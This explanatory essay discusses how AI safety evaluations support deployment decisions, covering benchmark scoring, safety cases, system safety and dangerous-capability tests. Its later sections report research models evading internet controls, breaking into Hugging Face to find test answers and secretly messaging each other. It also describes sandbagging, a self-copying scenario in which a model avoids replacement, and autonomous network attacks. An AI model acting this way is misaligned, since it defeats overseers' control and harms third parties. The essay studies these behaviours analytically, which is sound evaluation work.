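Both decisions start from the same scoring step, which can go wrong even in well-known benchmarks. *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (Hua, Na and colleagues, 2026) examined the test code for 25 public tasks in APEX-SWE, a benchmark for software agents. In 13 of them, an agent could alter the source data and still pass every test. One task requires the agent to upload a file of user records. Its six tests check, among other things, that the agent's script runs and puts a non-empty file in the right place, but none compares the records with the originals.

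A refusal test can have a similar fault. Suppose the laboratory's scoring program counts any reply containing an apology as a refusal, and a person who rereads the 970 "refusals" finds that 20 apologize and then give the instructions anyway. The true refusal rate is then 95 percent, with 50 failures instead of 30. The laboratory also has to decide which requests are harmful, which already involves judging who is likely to send them. It can limit this problem by publishing the list of requests and the rule for compiling it.

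To generalize, the laboratory has to show that the model would refuse about 95 percent of further requests from the same source. Freiesleben and Zezulka require that the model hasn't been trained on the test requests and that the requests are a large enough independent random sample. With 1,000 independent requests, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is about 1.4 percentage points. If the laboratory instead wrote 50 requests in 20 versions each, and the model treats all versions of a request alike, the laboratory has only 50 independent results and the margin is about 6 points.

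The decisions need different evidence from here on.

| | Public chatbot | Agent with access to company files |
|---|---|---|
| What differs from the test | Long conversations, other languages, users who work at getting around refusals | Tools, long tasks, documents written by outsiders, actions as well as replies |
| Evidence for extrapolation | Realistic conversations with the release filters on, including attempts by skilled attackers | Trials on a copy of the files, counting those wrongly opened, changed or sent out |
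| Benefits and harms to weigh | Help for ordinary users, harmful answers, legitimate requests refused | Hours saved, leaked secrets, damaged records |
| Alternatives to compare | Stronger filters, a smaller first release | Read-only access, a single folder, a person's approval before anything leaves the company |

Extrapolating the refusal rate to the chatbot is plausible but risky. *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) cites an attack that gradually escalates its demands over a conversation. It succeeded 56 percent of the time against GPT-4, a much older model, and a single-message test would have missed it. The refusal rate is barely relevant to the agent, which may do harm while carrying out an innocent request, such as deleting the only copy of a contract when an employee asks it to tidy a folder.

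For the decision step, Freiesleben and Zezulka, following Kane, also require that a decision rule reflect the benefits and harms of acting on it, treat different groups fairly, and have no bad wider effects. If the laboratory released any chatbot that refused at least 95 percent of the list, its engineers might train the model to refuse anything that resembles the list. The score would rise, but the model would also turn away people with ordinary medical questions.

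Freiesleben and Zezulka's list of inferences and conditions uses the word "purpose" only at the decision. But for extrapolation, they require that a model perform robustly on related problems, and the scope of the claim determines which problems are relevant. A researcher can extrapolate from one list of requests to another without a product in mind. A laboratory that wants to know how often its model will refuse in practice has to specify the deployment context, because the rate depends on the mix of requests. Claims about safety in use therefore first require a deployment context at extrapolation, and then the decision-maker's aims at the decision. Neither the context nor the aims have to match the provider's declared intended purpose.

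### When sound steps don't connect

Even if separate studies support every step of an argument, they may not support the whole argument because, as Reynolds points out, one study's conclusion may not be the premise that the next study needs. To check, he compares what the two studies evaluated, the cases they covered, the conditions, the outcome, and the time period. Two studies of "legal tasks", for example, may differ on all five.

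Sellers of legal research software advertised their tools as free of hallucinations (invented or unsupported statements) because the tools searched an authoritative legal database. When researchers tested two of the leading products, they found hallucinations on more than 17 percent of queries. Even if the database was excellent, nobody had shown that the tools' answers would be faithful to it.

A subtler failure can occur when the studies do match. Suppose the laboratory compares two models on the same 1,000 harmful requests. Model A gives 20 harmful answers and model B gives 100. A second study finds that a filter blocks 90 percent of these 120 answers. It is tempting to conclude that A would let 2 harmful answers through and B would let 10 through. The correct calculation for each model is:

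P(harm gets through) = P(harmful answer) × P(filter misses it, given a harmful answer from that model)

The 90 percent is an average over both models. If B's harmful answers are crude and A's are subtle, the filter might block 98 of B's 100 but only 10 of A's 20, which is still 108 out of 120. It would then let through 10 harmful answers from A and 2 from B, so the laboratory would have picked the wrong model. Both studies were accurate, but combining them would have been sound only if the filter had worked equally well on both models' harmful answers.

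Often the best remedy is to test the complete system directly. Reynolds calls this replacement because the local test replaces the long argument from a benchmark. In his invented example, a law firm will accept substantive defects in at most 3 percent of the memos that an AI system drafts and a lawyer reviews. The firm finds 1 defective memo among 200 about termination clauses, so the 95 percent upper limit on the defect rate is 2.35 percent. It finds 18 among 200 about notice periods, where even the lower limit is 5.9 percent. The firm can use the system for termination clauses without settling whether the model is good at legal reasoning, but the result applies only to its own system, reviewers and kinds of request.

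### Asking a model what it would do

Many tests of values and safety describe a situation to a language model and ask what it would do. In one example from Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, the model plays a babysitter choosing between keeping a child safe and exposing the child to something potentially lethal. Researchers combine the answers into a score for trustworthiness or ethics. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young argue that such scores don't support extrapolating to agents built on the same models.

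They identify two assumptions behind the inference. The model's answers have to predict how it behaves once developers connect it to tools, memory and instructions, and its behavior in one real situation has to predict its behavior in another. They focus on the first and give four reasons to doubt it. An agent receives a stream of messy information instead of a short description. It can take a wide range of actions instead of picking from a few options. It acts over many steps and responds to what happens. The surrounding software also makes it plan and remember.

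Their example contrasts a question with the situation it describes. In the question, a model is told that its company will replace it tomorrow and is asked whether it would secretly copy itself. A working agent would instead find an email about an upgrade among lunch plans, a fire safety policy and a list of files. Nobody would tell the agent that the email concerned it or that it could copy itself, and nobody would ask it for a decision.

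The most direct evidence comes from studies in which models usually refused harmful requests in chat but often carried them out as agents, even without a jailbreak. In another study, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in tasks where it acted as an agent. Reynolds cites a related finding that ranking models by their answers to psychological questionnaires for humans didn't reproduce their ranking by behavior in matched tasks. For sexism and racism, the two rankings ran in opposite directions.

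Some of Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's other evidence is weaker. For example, they note that access to tools raised a model's accuracy on questions about time from 3.9 to 27.3 percent. This shows that tools change what a model can do, but not that the model misreports what it would choose to do. They concede that their evidence is preliminary and the question remains open, and they allow that a well-designed questionnaire could be valid for narrow risks in chat.

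The refusal test is better evidence about a chatbot than a questionnaire is, because the model actually refuses or complies instead of predicting what it would do. This advantage doesn't help much with the agent, since the studies of harmful requests found the gap in this same kind of behavior.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young suggest checking either kind of safety test by deliberately training models to have a known bad tendency, then seeing whether the test detects it in different situations and with different tools. A test that misses all of these models is worthless for that tendency. Passing this check is useful evidence for a test, but the test could still miss a model that detects when it is being tested and behaves well for that reason.

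### What a score means without a use

A score can mean something without an intended use. "The model refused 950 of these 1,000 requests, sent as single messages under these settings" is true or false whatever anyone plans to do with the model. Reynolds distinguishes four roles for a score: describing a result, measuring an ability, predicting something else, and informing a decision. Describing a result requires correct scoring and arithmetic, and sound sampling if the description covers more than the requests tested, but it doesn't require a deployment context.

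A researcher can compare two training methods by their refusal rates without any view about who will buy the models or what they will use them for. Messick might reply that interpreting a test is already a way of using it. In that broad sense the researcher is using the scores, but this use doesn't require the kind of purpose that general-purpose models lack.

The description has to stay narrow, though. All 950 refusals fit "the model refuses harmful requests", but they fit "the model refuses harmful requests that arrive as single messages in English" equally well. Both statements cover every request in the test, but only the first covers a long conversation in Polish. Reynolds takes this point from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who showed that the same observations always fit rival generalizations. More requests of the same kind won't show which statement is right, but a few Polish conversations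 might.

An accurate description can also leave out what the next evaluator needs. If an updated model also refuses 950 requests, it may fail on the same 50 as before, or it may have fixed 40 failures and introduced 40 new ones. A company that sees only "95 percent" can't tell whether the failures have changed. Reynolds reports data from a study that added irrelevant text to benchmark questions. Across 32 comparisons, the average score typically moved by less than one percentage point, while scores on individual questions moved by nearly seven points on average. If the laboratory publishes the result for each request, the company can see whether any new failures involve the kinds of request its customers send.

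## Whether a model can be called safe apart from its setting

Without knowing who will use its model, a laboratory can truthfully report that the model refused 950 of 1,000 harmful requests. But many safety engineers would object if the laboratory then called the model safe, because they consider safety a property of the whole system of machines, people and surroundings in which the model works.

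### Reliable parts in unsafe systems

This view comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that finds hazards and controls them through design and management. Its best-known writer is the engineer Nancy Leveson. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies her work to AI. A system in Leveson's sense includes the people who operate it, their instructions and the organization they work for, so the AI is only the technical part of the system.

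Leveson warns against confusing safety with reliability. A part is reliable if it keeps doing what its designers specified. Reliability used to be a good guide to safety, because most accidents began with a broken part. But systems that depend on software can cause accidents even when every part works as specified.

Suppose a hospital uses a chat model to draft the letter that each patient takes home to the family doctor. The model accurately copies the patient's medicines from the pharmacy's list, and the list correctly shows what the pharmacy has supplied. One morning, a ward doctor stops a patient's blood thinner and records this in her notes, as the rules require, but the pharmacy doesn't update its list until the evening. The patient goes home before then with instructions to keep taking a drug that could now make him bleed to death. Testing how accurately the model copies could not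 have revealed this fault.

Dobbe's own example is face recognition, which can be very accurate and still help somebody persecute a minority. This is a fair example of a reliable part causing harm, but the harm depends on bad intentions. Leveson's point also covers accidents in which everybody means well, like the one with the blood thinner.

Dobbe uses weather forecasts in aviation as an example of the opposite case, an unreliable part in a safe system. Forecasts are sometimes wrong, but crews get fresh measurements and train for sudden changes, so a bad forecast typically leads to financial losses rather than deaths. This works because the measurements don't depend on the forecast, whereas a pharmacist who checked the discharge letter against the same outdated list would miss the error.

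### "Safe general-purpose AI"

Dobbe was responding to the first International AI Safety Report, which 96 experts had published a week earlier. The report defined the safety of an AI system as the property of avoiding harmful outputs. Dobbe concluded that "safe general-purpose AI" is an oxymoron.

Dobbe argues that safety goals make sense only for a whole system in a known setting, so nobody can make any claim about the safety of a model alone. His other argument is about complexity. Leveson writes of a "curse of flexibility": no physical limit stops developers from adding functions to software, and they tend to patch faults with more software instead of rethinking the design. Dobbe considers large generative models the extreme case of this, since even their developers don't understand how they work. Other companies then build products on these models, which puts more distance between the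 programmers and the people who know the setting, such as a hospital or a power grid. He recommends simpler systems for many safety-critical settings.

The two arguments support different conclusions. If "safe" means nothing without a setting, then "unsafe" means nothing either. The phrase "safe general-purpose AI" would be incomplete, not contradictory, just as calling a ladder "long enough" is incomplete without saying what it has to reach. The argument from complexity gives a reason to expect more accidents from general-purpose models, but this prediction is testable. A hospital could run a general model and a purpose-built program on the same old records. The purpose-built program might be easier to analyze and still miss a blood thinner mentioned in a doctor's note, because it reads only the medicines list.

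Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI safety is not a model property*, reach a similar position by considering misuse. Their best example is the phishing email, which tricks its reader into opening a harmful link. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a request to click. The harmful content is on the linked web page, which is not shown to the model, so the only way a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails is to refuse to write any emails. They conclude that evaluators have to specify a context "before we can even meaningfully ask an AI safety question".

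They apply the claim mainly to misuse and think it holds less strongly for accidents and bias. They also make an exception for material that is harmful whatever anyone does with it, such as sexual images of children. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, but withdrew them after a reader pointed out that a model can't determine who has consented. Many developers make their models refuse all nude images anyway, which restricts users far less than a ban on emails would. So a developer can sometimes address safety without knowing the context, provided that refusing a whole class of requests has little effect on users.

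Cullen (2024) replied in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or its setting. This contradicts the title of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property*, but is compatible with most of the essay, which allows that training and attacking models has some value.

Their more recent writing has a milder tone. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they accept that good pre-release testing could give defenders more time to prepare. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe alignment (work on the model's own goals and behavior) as one of a broad range of defenses. They want society's ability to withstand harm to become central, so most of the defenses they propose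 still lie outside the model.

### Writing down where a system may operate

If safety depends on the setting, an evaluator needs a way to describe the setting. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (Khlaaf, 2023) borrows one from self-driving cars, the operational design domain, which states the conditions under which a system is designed to work safely. A car may be safe on a highway in clear weather but not on city streets or in a storm. Khlaaf argues that without such a domain nobody can assess the risks of a general model, because it has too many applications. She compares this with aviation, where regulators approve a particular aircraft design and have no procedure for a generic vehicle.

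The domain includes what the system is for, but Khlaaf doesn't count achieving that purpose as safety. In one of her examples, a self-driving car has to get into the right lane before a turn. This is a system requirement because it expresses what the designers want. The matching safety requirement is that the car must not cross a lane boundary if this would force another road user to brake, speed up or swerve harder than a stated limit. A car could make every turn correctly and still cause crashes behind it. Like Scriven, Khlaaf thinks an evaluator who checks only the stated goals can miss harm that comes from pursuing them.

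Khlaaf's version for AI has five categories. The first is the application, and the second is people, including users, anyone whose data the system processes and anyone meant to supervise it. The third, which she calls the vector, covers the data, software and interfaces through which harm could arise or spread. The fourth is protected characteristics, such as age, disability and language, and the fifth is assets, such as data, money and staff.

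The assessor chooses one application and one level of detail, such as the system's design or its daily operation. She goes through combinations of the categories and asks what could go wrong. For each hazard (a potential source of harm), she records what would trigger it and its possible consequences. She rates its severity from 1 (catastrophic) to 4 (minor) and its frequency from A (frequent) to E (improbable).

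One of Khlaaf's entries describes a program for detecting skin cancer that was trained on pictures that don't represent all patients well. When used on a patient who isn't white, the program could miss a cancer. Khlaaf rates this hazard 2B, meaning critical and probable. The assessor then proposes a change to reduce the risk, rates the hazard again, and repeats this until no unacceptable risk remains. The changes become safety requirements for the system.

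A short domain for the hospital's letter-writing assistant might look like this:

| Category | Inside the domain | Outside the domain |
|---|---|---|
| Application | Drafting discharge letters for adults on three general wards | Diagnosis, choosing doses, intensive care, maternity |
| People | Ward doctors, who check and sign every letter | Patients or relatives using the assistant themselves |
| Vector | One patient's typed notes, test results and pharmacy list; drafts go to a separate folder | Scanned handwriting, the open web, changes to the patient's record |
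| Protected characteristics | Adults of any age, with separate tests for patients over 75 and those who needed an interpreter | Children, pregnant patients |
| Assets | Patients' records, kept on the hospital's own servers | Billing and staff records |

The assessor finds hazards by combining the rows. Patients over 75 often take many medicines, doctors may change these on the last morning, and the assistant reads both the doctors' notes and a pharmacy list that may be hours old. A letter could therefore list a drug that a doctor has stopped. The worst effect is death, so the severity is 1.

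Suppose the assessor runs the assistant on 1,000 old records and finds this error in four letters. Khlaaf counts a frequency between one in 1,000 and one in ten as "occasional", so the rating is 1C. The hospital's software could compare the notes with the list and hold any letter where they disagree until a pharmacist has checked it. If this stops nine errors in ten, the rate falls to 0.04 percent and the rating to 1D. With 10,000 discharges a year, about four wrong letters would still reach the ward doctor for signing, and the hospital has to decide whether it can accept that.

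Khlaaf leaves open how to estimate the likelihood of a hazard, which is often the hardest step. The hospital can estimate it from old records, and can enforce its limits because it controls who logs in and which files the assistant can open. The developer of a public chatbot has much less control, because a user who wants a diagnosis can ask for one.

The assessment also takes a lot of work. Even for a single application, the main entries in Khlaaf's other four categories make several thousand combinations, so an assessor has to choose which to consider. Khlaaf requires a separate assessment for each intended use, and a developer with thousands of customers can't assess every use.

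### Safety cases and their scope

Once the hospital has listed its hazards and controls, somebody has to argue that the controls are enough. Engineers call this argument and its supporting evidence a safety case. British regulators formally introduced safety cases for the nuclear industry in 1965. A widely used definition requires a safety case to show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment".

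Writing a safety case doesn't by itself make anything safer. In a comment on the forum post *Systems that cannot be unsafe cannot be safe*, a reader imagined the same metal rod in a car in two worlds, one with a safety standard that the rod meets and one with no standard. The car is equally safe in both, but using the rod is much less sensible in the second world, because people there lack a reason to trust it. A safety case is meant to supply that reason.

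Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, proposed the method for the most capable general-purpose models. In their version, the developer has to state the scope of the case, including a description of the model and its safeguards, who will have access, which later changes would require a new case, and any excluded uses, such as medical diagnosis. Their sample case covers a model that anyone with a free online account can use. It is meant to show that the chance of the model causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people is below one in ten million a year.

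The older definition requires an application and an environment. Buhl and colleagues instead require an "operational context", which they say can be many people using the model in open-ended ways. Their sample case therefore describes a setting but no application. They admit that this makes it virtually impossible to assess every risk scenario individually.

Waiting for accidents wouldn't supply the evidence either. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about 30 million years of operation without such an event to support a limit of one in ten million a year. The developer therefore needs an argument that holds across all uses. Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that the model was incapable of causing serious harm. For more capable models, they expected either better methods or narrower cases, each covering a specific application.

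In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but departed from the engineering practice. They object to researchers' proposals to test a finished model and argue for its release if the tests find no serious problem. Engineers argue that an aircraft engine is safe by pointing to careful decisions throughout its design, not merely to the fact that test planes haven't crashed. Tests, such as what happens when a bird hits a propeller, are one part of the argument.

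Feakins and colleagues want the developer to start the safety case before training and keep revising it until the system is retired. The developer would identify events that could cause harm, remove their sources where possible, and otherwise make the events less likely or less severe. It would then document the remaining risk and name someone responsible for deciding whether to accept it or spend more to reduce it.

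They apply this to models that could help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The training data contain relevant knowledge and are too large for the developer to remove all of it. The developer therefore uses people's ratings of answers to train the model to refuse, and adds further training for the harmful requests that still succeed. Training on people's ratings can also make a model flatter its users more, so somebody has to decide whether to accept more flattery in return for the refusals.

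A record like this would be much better evidence than a set of clean tests, but it wouldn't narrow the scope. The main claim in their worked example is that a frontier AI system does not lead to catastrophic impact, with no application or environment specified. A hospital that read the whole case would learn a lot about the developer's precautions against weapons, but nothing about stopped medicines.

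For catastrophes so severe that the harm seems infinite, they also recommend the British rule that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable". This rule lets a developer stop when further precautions would cost grossly more than they are worth. But if the harm really were infinite, any precaution that reduced its probability would be worth the cost, so the rule works only if somebody puts a finite value on the catastrophe.

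### Parts for a car that doesn't exist yet

Car makers have dealt with a similar difficulty. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, engineers normally begin with a complete function in a particular vehicle, such as power steering. They work out what could go wrong on the road, set safety goals, and derive requirements for each part. A chip maker often can't work in this order because it may design a processor before knowing which cars will contain it.

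The standard therefore lets a supplier develop a "safety element out of context", a safety-related part not designed for a specific vehicle. The supplier assumes a use and the requirements that use would impose. For example, it might assume that its chip has to report any memory error within 10 milliseconds and that a separate circuit will then switch off the steering motor. It designs and tests the chip on these assumptions and gives the customer those assumptions in writing.

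The car maker, as the integrator, has to check the assumptions against the actual car. If the car has no separate circuit, the car maker must add one, get the chip changed or show that the difference doesn't matter. Despite Khlaaf's comparison, aviation has a similar arrangement. Regulators certify engines separately from aircraft, subject to stated operating limits.

This practice is consistent with Leveson's view. The chip maker claims only that the chip will meet certain requirements if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold, not that the chip is safe, and the car maker still has to show that the car is safe. But the practice counts against Dobbe's stronger statement that nobody can make any claim about safety without knowing the setting, because the chip maker's conditional claim is useful before anyone has designed the car.

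Feakins and colleagues oppose writing a separate safety case for one stage of a model's development, such as its initial training, because the stages affect one another. The car industry offers a partial answer. Chips and steering motors also affect one another, and car makers manage this by requiring each supplier to state what it assumes about the other parts.

### What a model's developer could assume

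The developer of a chat model could publish assumptions of the same kind. For a model that it sells to businesses, they might include these:

| The developer assumes that | So it tests | The customer checks this by |
|---|---|---|
| Every message passes through the supplied filters | The model and filters together | Looking for routes around the filters |
| The model can read files but not change or send them | Written answers, not actions | Auditing the model's permissions |
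| A qualified reader catches 90 percent of serious errors | How often drafts contain serious errors | Planting errors and counting those caught |
| At most 1 percent of messages come from people in distress | A mix with 1 percent of such messages | Sampling real messages every month |
| Nobody retrains the model | One fixed version | Comparing the version in use with the tested one |

The third assumption shows why the customer's check matters. Suppose the developer finds serious errors in 1 percent of drafts and assumes that readers will catch 90 percent of them, so that 0.1 percent of letters go out with a serious error. The hospital plants 100 errors in practice letters about invented patients, and its doctors catch only 60. At that rate, 0.4 percent of letters would go out with a serious error, four times the developer's figure. The hospital then has to add a pharmacist's check, make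 the drafts shorter so that errors are easier to see, or decide against the model. The developer couldn't have discovered this, because the catch rate depends on how busy the hospital's doctors are.

Customers therefore have to do much of the checking, in addition to any legal duties they have. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly observes that the expertise needed to reduce harm often lies outside the companies that develop models. A large hospital could probably do this checking, but a small clinic might not have the staff.

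The hospital will often buy its assistant from a software company that built it on another developer's model. That company can check the filters and permissions, but it has to leave the hospital to check the assumption about readers. A developer that runs its own public chatbot is also the integrator, so it has to check its own assumptions about users or pay an outsider to check them.

The comparison with chips is weaker in some respects. A chip maker can state exactly what the chip should do after a memory error, but no one can write an equally complete specification for refusing harmful requests. As Khlaaf points out, a model's design determines how it learns but not what it learns. Many of the assumptions about a chip also concern voltages and delays, which change little from week to week. Doctors' attention does change, so the hospital would have to repeat its test with planted errors.

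### A hypothetical purpose

A chip maker that assumes its chip will control a steering motor is evaluating the chip for a hypothetical purpose. The assumptions made about a chat model are more mixed. Those about filters, permissions and retraining describe a setting, and could apply equally to a model that drafts discharge letters, reviews contracts or translates poems. A developer can test a model in such a setting without assuming a particular job for it.

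The assumption about readers is different because what counts as a "serious error" depends on what the drafts are for. In a discharge letter it might be a mistake about a stopped medicine, and in a contract it might be a missing deadline. A developer that publishes a rate of serious errors has therefore chosen a purpose, even if only as an example. So this kind of evaluation doesn't need a declared purpose, but it always needs a hypothetical setting. It also needs a hypothetical purpose when the result depends on which mistakes matter.

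Hypothetical purposes have an advantage over a declared one because the developer can use several. It could test the same model on writing discharge letters, reviewing contracts and tutoring, and publish the assumptions with each result. A customer that wants the model for another purpose could still use the results that depend only on the setting, but would have to run its own tests for serious errors.

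The developer may also choose assumptions that make its product look safer, such as a reader who never misses anything. A customer can guard against this if the developer publishes the error rate both before and after review. The hospital can then replace the assumed 90 percent with its own 60 percent.

All of this relies on customers wanting the assumptions to be true. A fraudster who uses the model has no interest in checking them and may break them deliberately. If anyone can download the model's parameters, the developer has to assume that some users will remove the filters, connect the model to better tools and retrain it not to refuse requests. The developer can then ask what those users could do with the model.

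## Tests for dangerous capabilities, made before any use is declared

An evaluator can test what a hostile user could do with an AI model without knowing what the model is for. She starts with a harm that would be severe whoever caused it, such as a break-in at a power company, and writes a threat model. She then turns the steps of the threat into tasks, gives the AI model good tools and plenty of attempts, and compares its best performance with a threshold.

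The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described thresholds of this kind in 2023. A developer would choose them in advance, commit to particular precautions at each one, and be prepared to pause development or release if the precautions weren't in place.

### A threat in place of a purpose

OpenAI's internal safety policy, the *Preparedness Framework*, sets two thresholds, High and Critical. OpenAI commits not to release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. A model that reaches Critical also needs safeguards during development, "irrespective of deployment plans".

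Under the definition in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a model is Critical for cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and develop working attacks on them. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target, given only a broad goal. The definition mentions no product or customer, but a tester who reads it knows what behavior to look for, which is what Tyler wanted from an objective.

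A score is hard to interpret without a threat model, just as it is without a use. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) covers 18 models and seven areas of risk. Its biological tests included spotting mistakes in laboratory protocols and answering questions about hazardous biology. Shanghai AI Lab couldn't rule out that most of the models had crossed its early-warning line for biological and chemical risks, and added that any further claim would need detailed threat modeling. For a high score to mean much, somebody has to specify who would use the knowledge, what else they would need, and which step they would otherwise get stuck on.

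Shanghai AI Lab describes each threat by the environment the model operates in, the source of the threat and the capability that makes it possible. The environment is hypothetical, like the one a chip maker assumes, so the evaluator doesn't have to wait for a provider to declare one.

With a threat model, evaluators also have much less need to know what mix of requests the system will receive. A criminal repeats whatever works, so they need to measure the system's best performance on harmful requests, however rare those requests are among ordinary users.

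OpenAI lists two ways a model could cause severe cyber harm: malicious people could use it, or the model itself could take actions that nobody authorized. An evaluator can write a threat model for either one by specifying the misuse or failure rather than an intended use.

In a sense, a threat model does supply a purpose, that of an imagined attacker. Alkin might have said so, since he thought that goal-free evaluators merely had broader goals. But nobody has to declare this purpose, and a provider can't avoid it by rewording its documents. Because a threat model leaves out the system's benefits, it can't replace an intended purpose when somebody has to weigh those benefits against the danger.

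### Inability and ability

The two possible results of such a test support very different conclusions. Suppose N people try to use a model for an attack. The expected number of successful attacks is:

N × a × c × d

Here a is the chance of getting past the access rules and safeguards, c is the chance that the unrestricted model can then carry out the attack, and d is the chance that the victim's defenders fail to stop it. If c is zero, the result is zero whatever a and d are. The evaluator can then say that the model adds almost none of this risk in any setting. This is why Buhl and colleagues expected early safety cases to argue that the model is unable to cause the harm.

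If c is 0.9, the expected number of successful attacks still depends on the other numbers. With 1,000 attempts, safeguards that stop 99 percent of them, and defenders who miss one attack in ten, it is 0.9. If anyone can download the model, so that the safeguards stop no attempts, and defenders miss half of the attacks, it is 450. The test has found a hazard, but the risk also depends on access and defense, which the test didn't measure.

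The argument from inability holds only if c is close to zero for everybody who might get hold of the model. A model can fail a test for many reasons even when c is not close to zero, and one is that the testers made too few attempts. A model that succeeds one time in four will fail ten times in a row about 6 percent of the time. Attackers can also try repeatedly, and at a success rate of 5 percent, 20 independent attempts give a 64 percent chance of at least one success.

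Testers may also try less hard than an attacker would to get the model to succeed. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, tests hacking ability on simulated networks called cyber ranges. One range, The Last Ones, requires a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI limited each run on it to 100 million tokens, the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. An attacker with more money could use more. The model may do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and Shanghai AI Lab tests for this. A model that can't complete an attack alone may still help a skilled person do so.

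The tasks may be a poor match for the threat. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports tests on real software and hardware in which neither GPT-6 Astra nor OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol solved any challenge in the top category, Elite. GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the Hard challenges but only 30 percent of the Medium ones. The categories therefore don't line up well with how difficult the challenges are for the model, and the Elite result may not mark a clear limit on its capabilities.

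Even a sound finding that a model can't do something applies only to the version and set of tools tested, so a developer has to repeat the test when either changes. No model could complete AISI's expert-level hacking tasks before April 2025, and a year later Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73 percent of them. The same model finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts, and AISI later found that a newer version finished it in 6 of 10.

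A high score can also mislead, though less often. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent on a public test of building attacks from known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model had seen the answers in training, so it made a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. GPT-6 Astra still did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the new test.

When the evidence is unclear, someone has to decide which error is worse. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out" that GPT-6 Astra had reached its Critical threshold, and tightened its precautions before it was sure. By September 1 it had concluded that the model had reached the threshold. Treating a model as dangerous while the evidence is uncertain seems right when the possible harm is severe. But an evaluator can almost never rule out everything, and if no new model can be ruled out, the threshold no longer separates one model from another.

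### The Zero Energy range

AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives the results from Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. Unlike the earlier ranges, Zero Energy had no deliberately planted way in, so a model had to find a route that the designers didn't know about. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the target as an enterprise network whose security design had been reviewed.

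Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI spent five months on the range, working with the security firm SpecterOps. The models worked without human help.

| Model | Completed runs in which it succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
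| GPT-5.6 Sol | none | – | – |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. According to Constantin, AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had expected the range "to hold for a lot longer".

If the 12 runs were independent, GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is at least 78 percent, with 95 percent confidence. That figure applies only to this network, because 12 break-ins at the same simulated company are not a sample of companies, just as 20 versions of one harmful request are not a sample of requests.

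Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) lists three reasons for caution. AISI tested the model with its cyber safeguards switched off, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the model a head start. The safeguards and the missing defenders belong to a and d in the formula above, so they don't weaken the finding that the model is capable. The setup error, however, bears on c. AISI would have to correct the error and test again to find out how much it helped, because more runs with the error in place couldn't show that.

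The result is strong evidence that the unrestricted model can plan and carry out a long attack on a well-built network that nobody is guarding. AISI thinks it supports OpenAI's Critical rating. The result doesn't show that a customer could do the same with the public product against a company whose staff respond to alarms.

OpenAI's tests of its safeguards give some evidence about the product. When testers tried to trick the models into helping with forbidden hacking, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5 percent of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59 percent. Automatic filters and account checks also apply to requests the models don't refuse, so the 8.5 percent that Astra didn't refuse isn't the value of a. That value also differs between customers, because OpenAI planned to open the most advanced hacking abilities only to a small group of testers at first, and later to more network defenders.

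For a model that anyone can download, a is close to 1. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports an AISI analysis in which downloadable models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking. If that gap holds, a model that nobody controls will match GPT-6.2 Astra at hacking by the middle of 2027. Restrictions on the public product would then give defenders only a few months of protection.

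### Harm before release

An AI system can cause serious harm before anyone declares a use for it, so an assessment that waits for a declared use may come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of several models, with fewer safeguards than its products have. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to look for answers to the test. They obtained limited private data and took full control of at least one server.

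The model mainly responsible was a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release. Nobody had declared a use for it or planned to, so an evaluator who insisted on knowing its intended purpose would never have started testing it.

The incident also exposes a weakness in thresholds. OpenAI calls GPT-6 Astra the first model it has placed at Critical, so in July none of its models had triggered the framework's rule about safeguards during development. The research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which took a smaller part in the break-in and failed every attempt at Zero Energy. Evidently, a model that fails on a hardened network may still be able to get into a real company.

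One reason may be that the agents worked together. They found ways to leave each other messages, shared what they discovered and divided up the work, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart. In 2025, Shanghai AI Lab had declined to rate the risk of collusion between agents, arguing that nobody can assess it from a model's capability alone.

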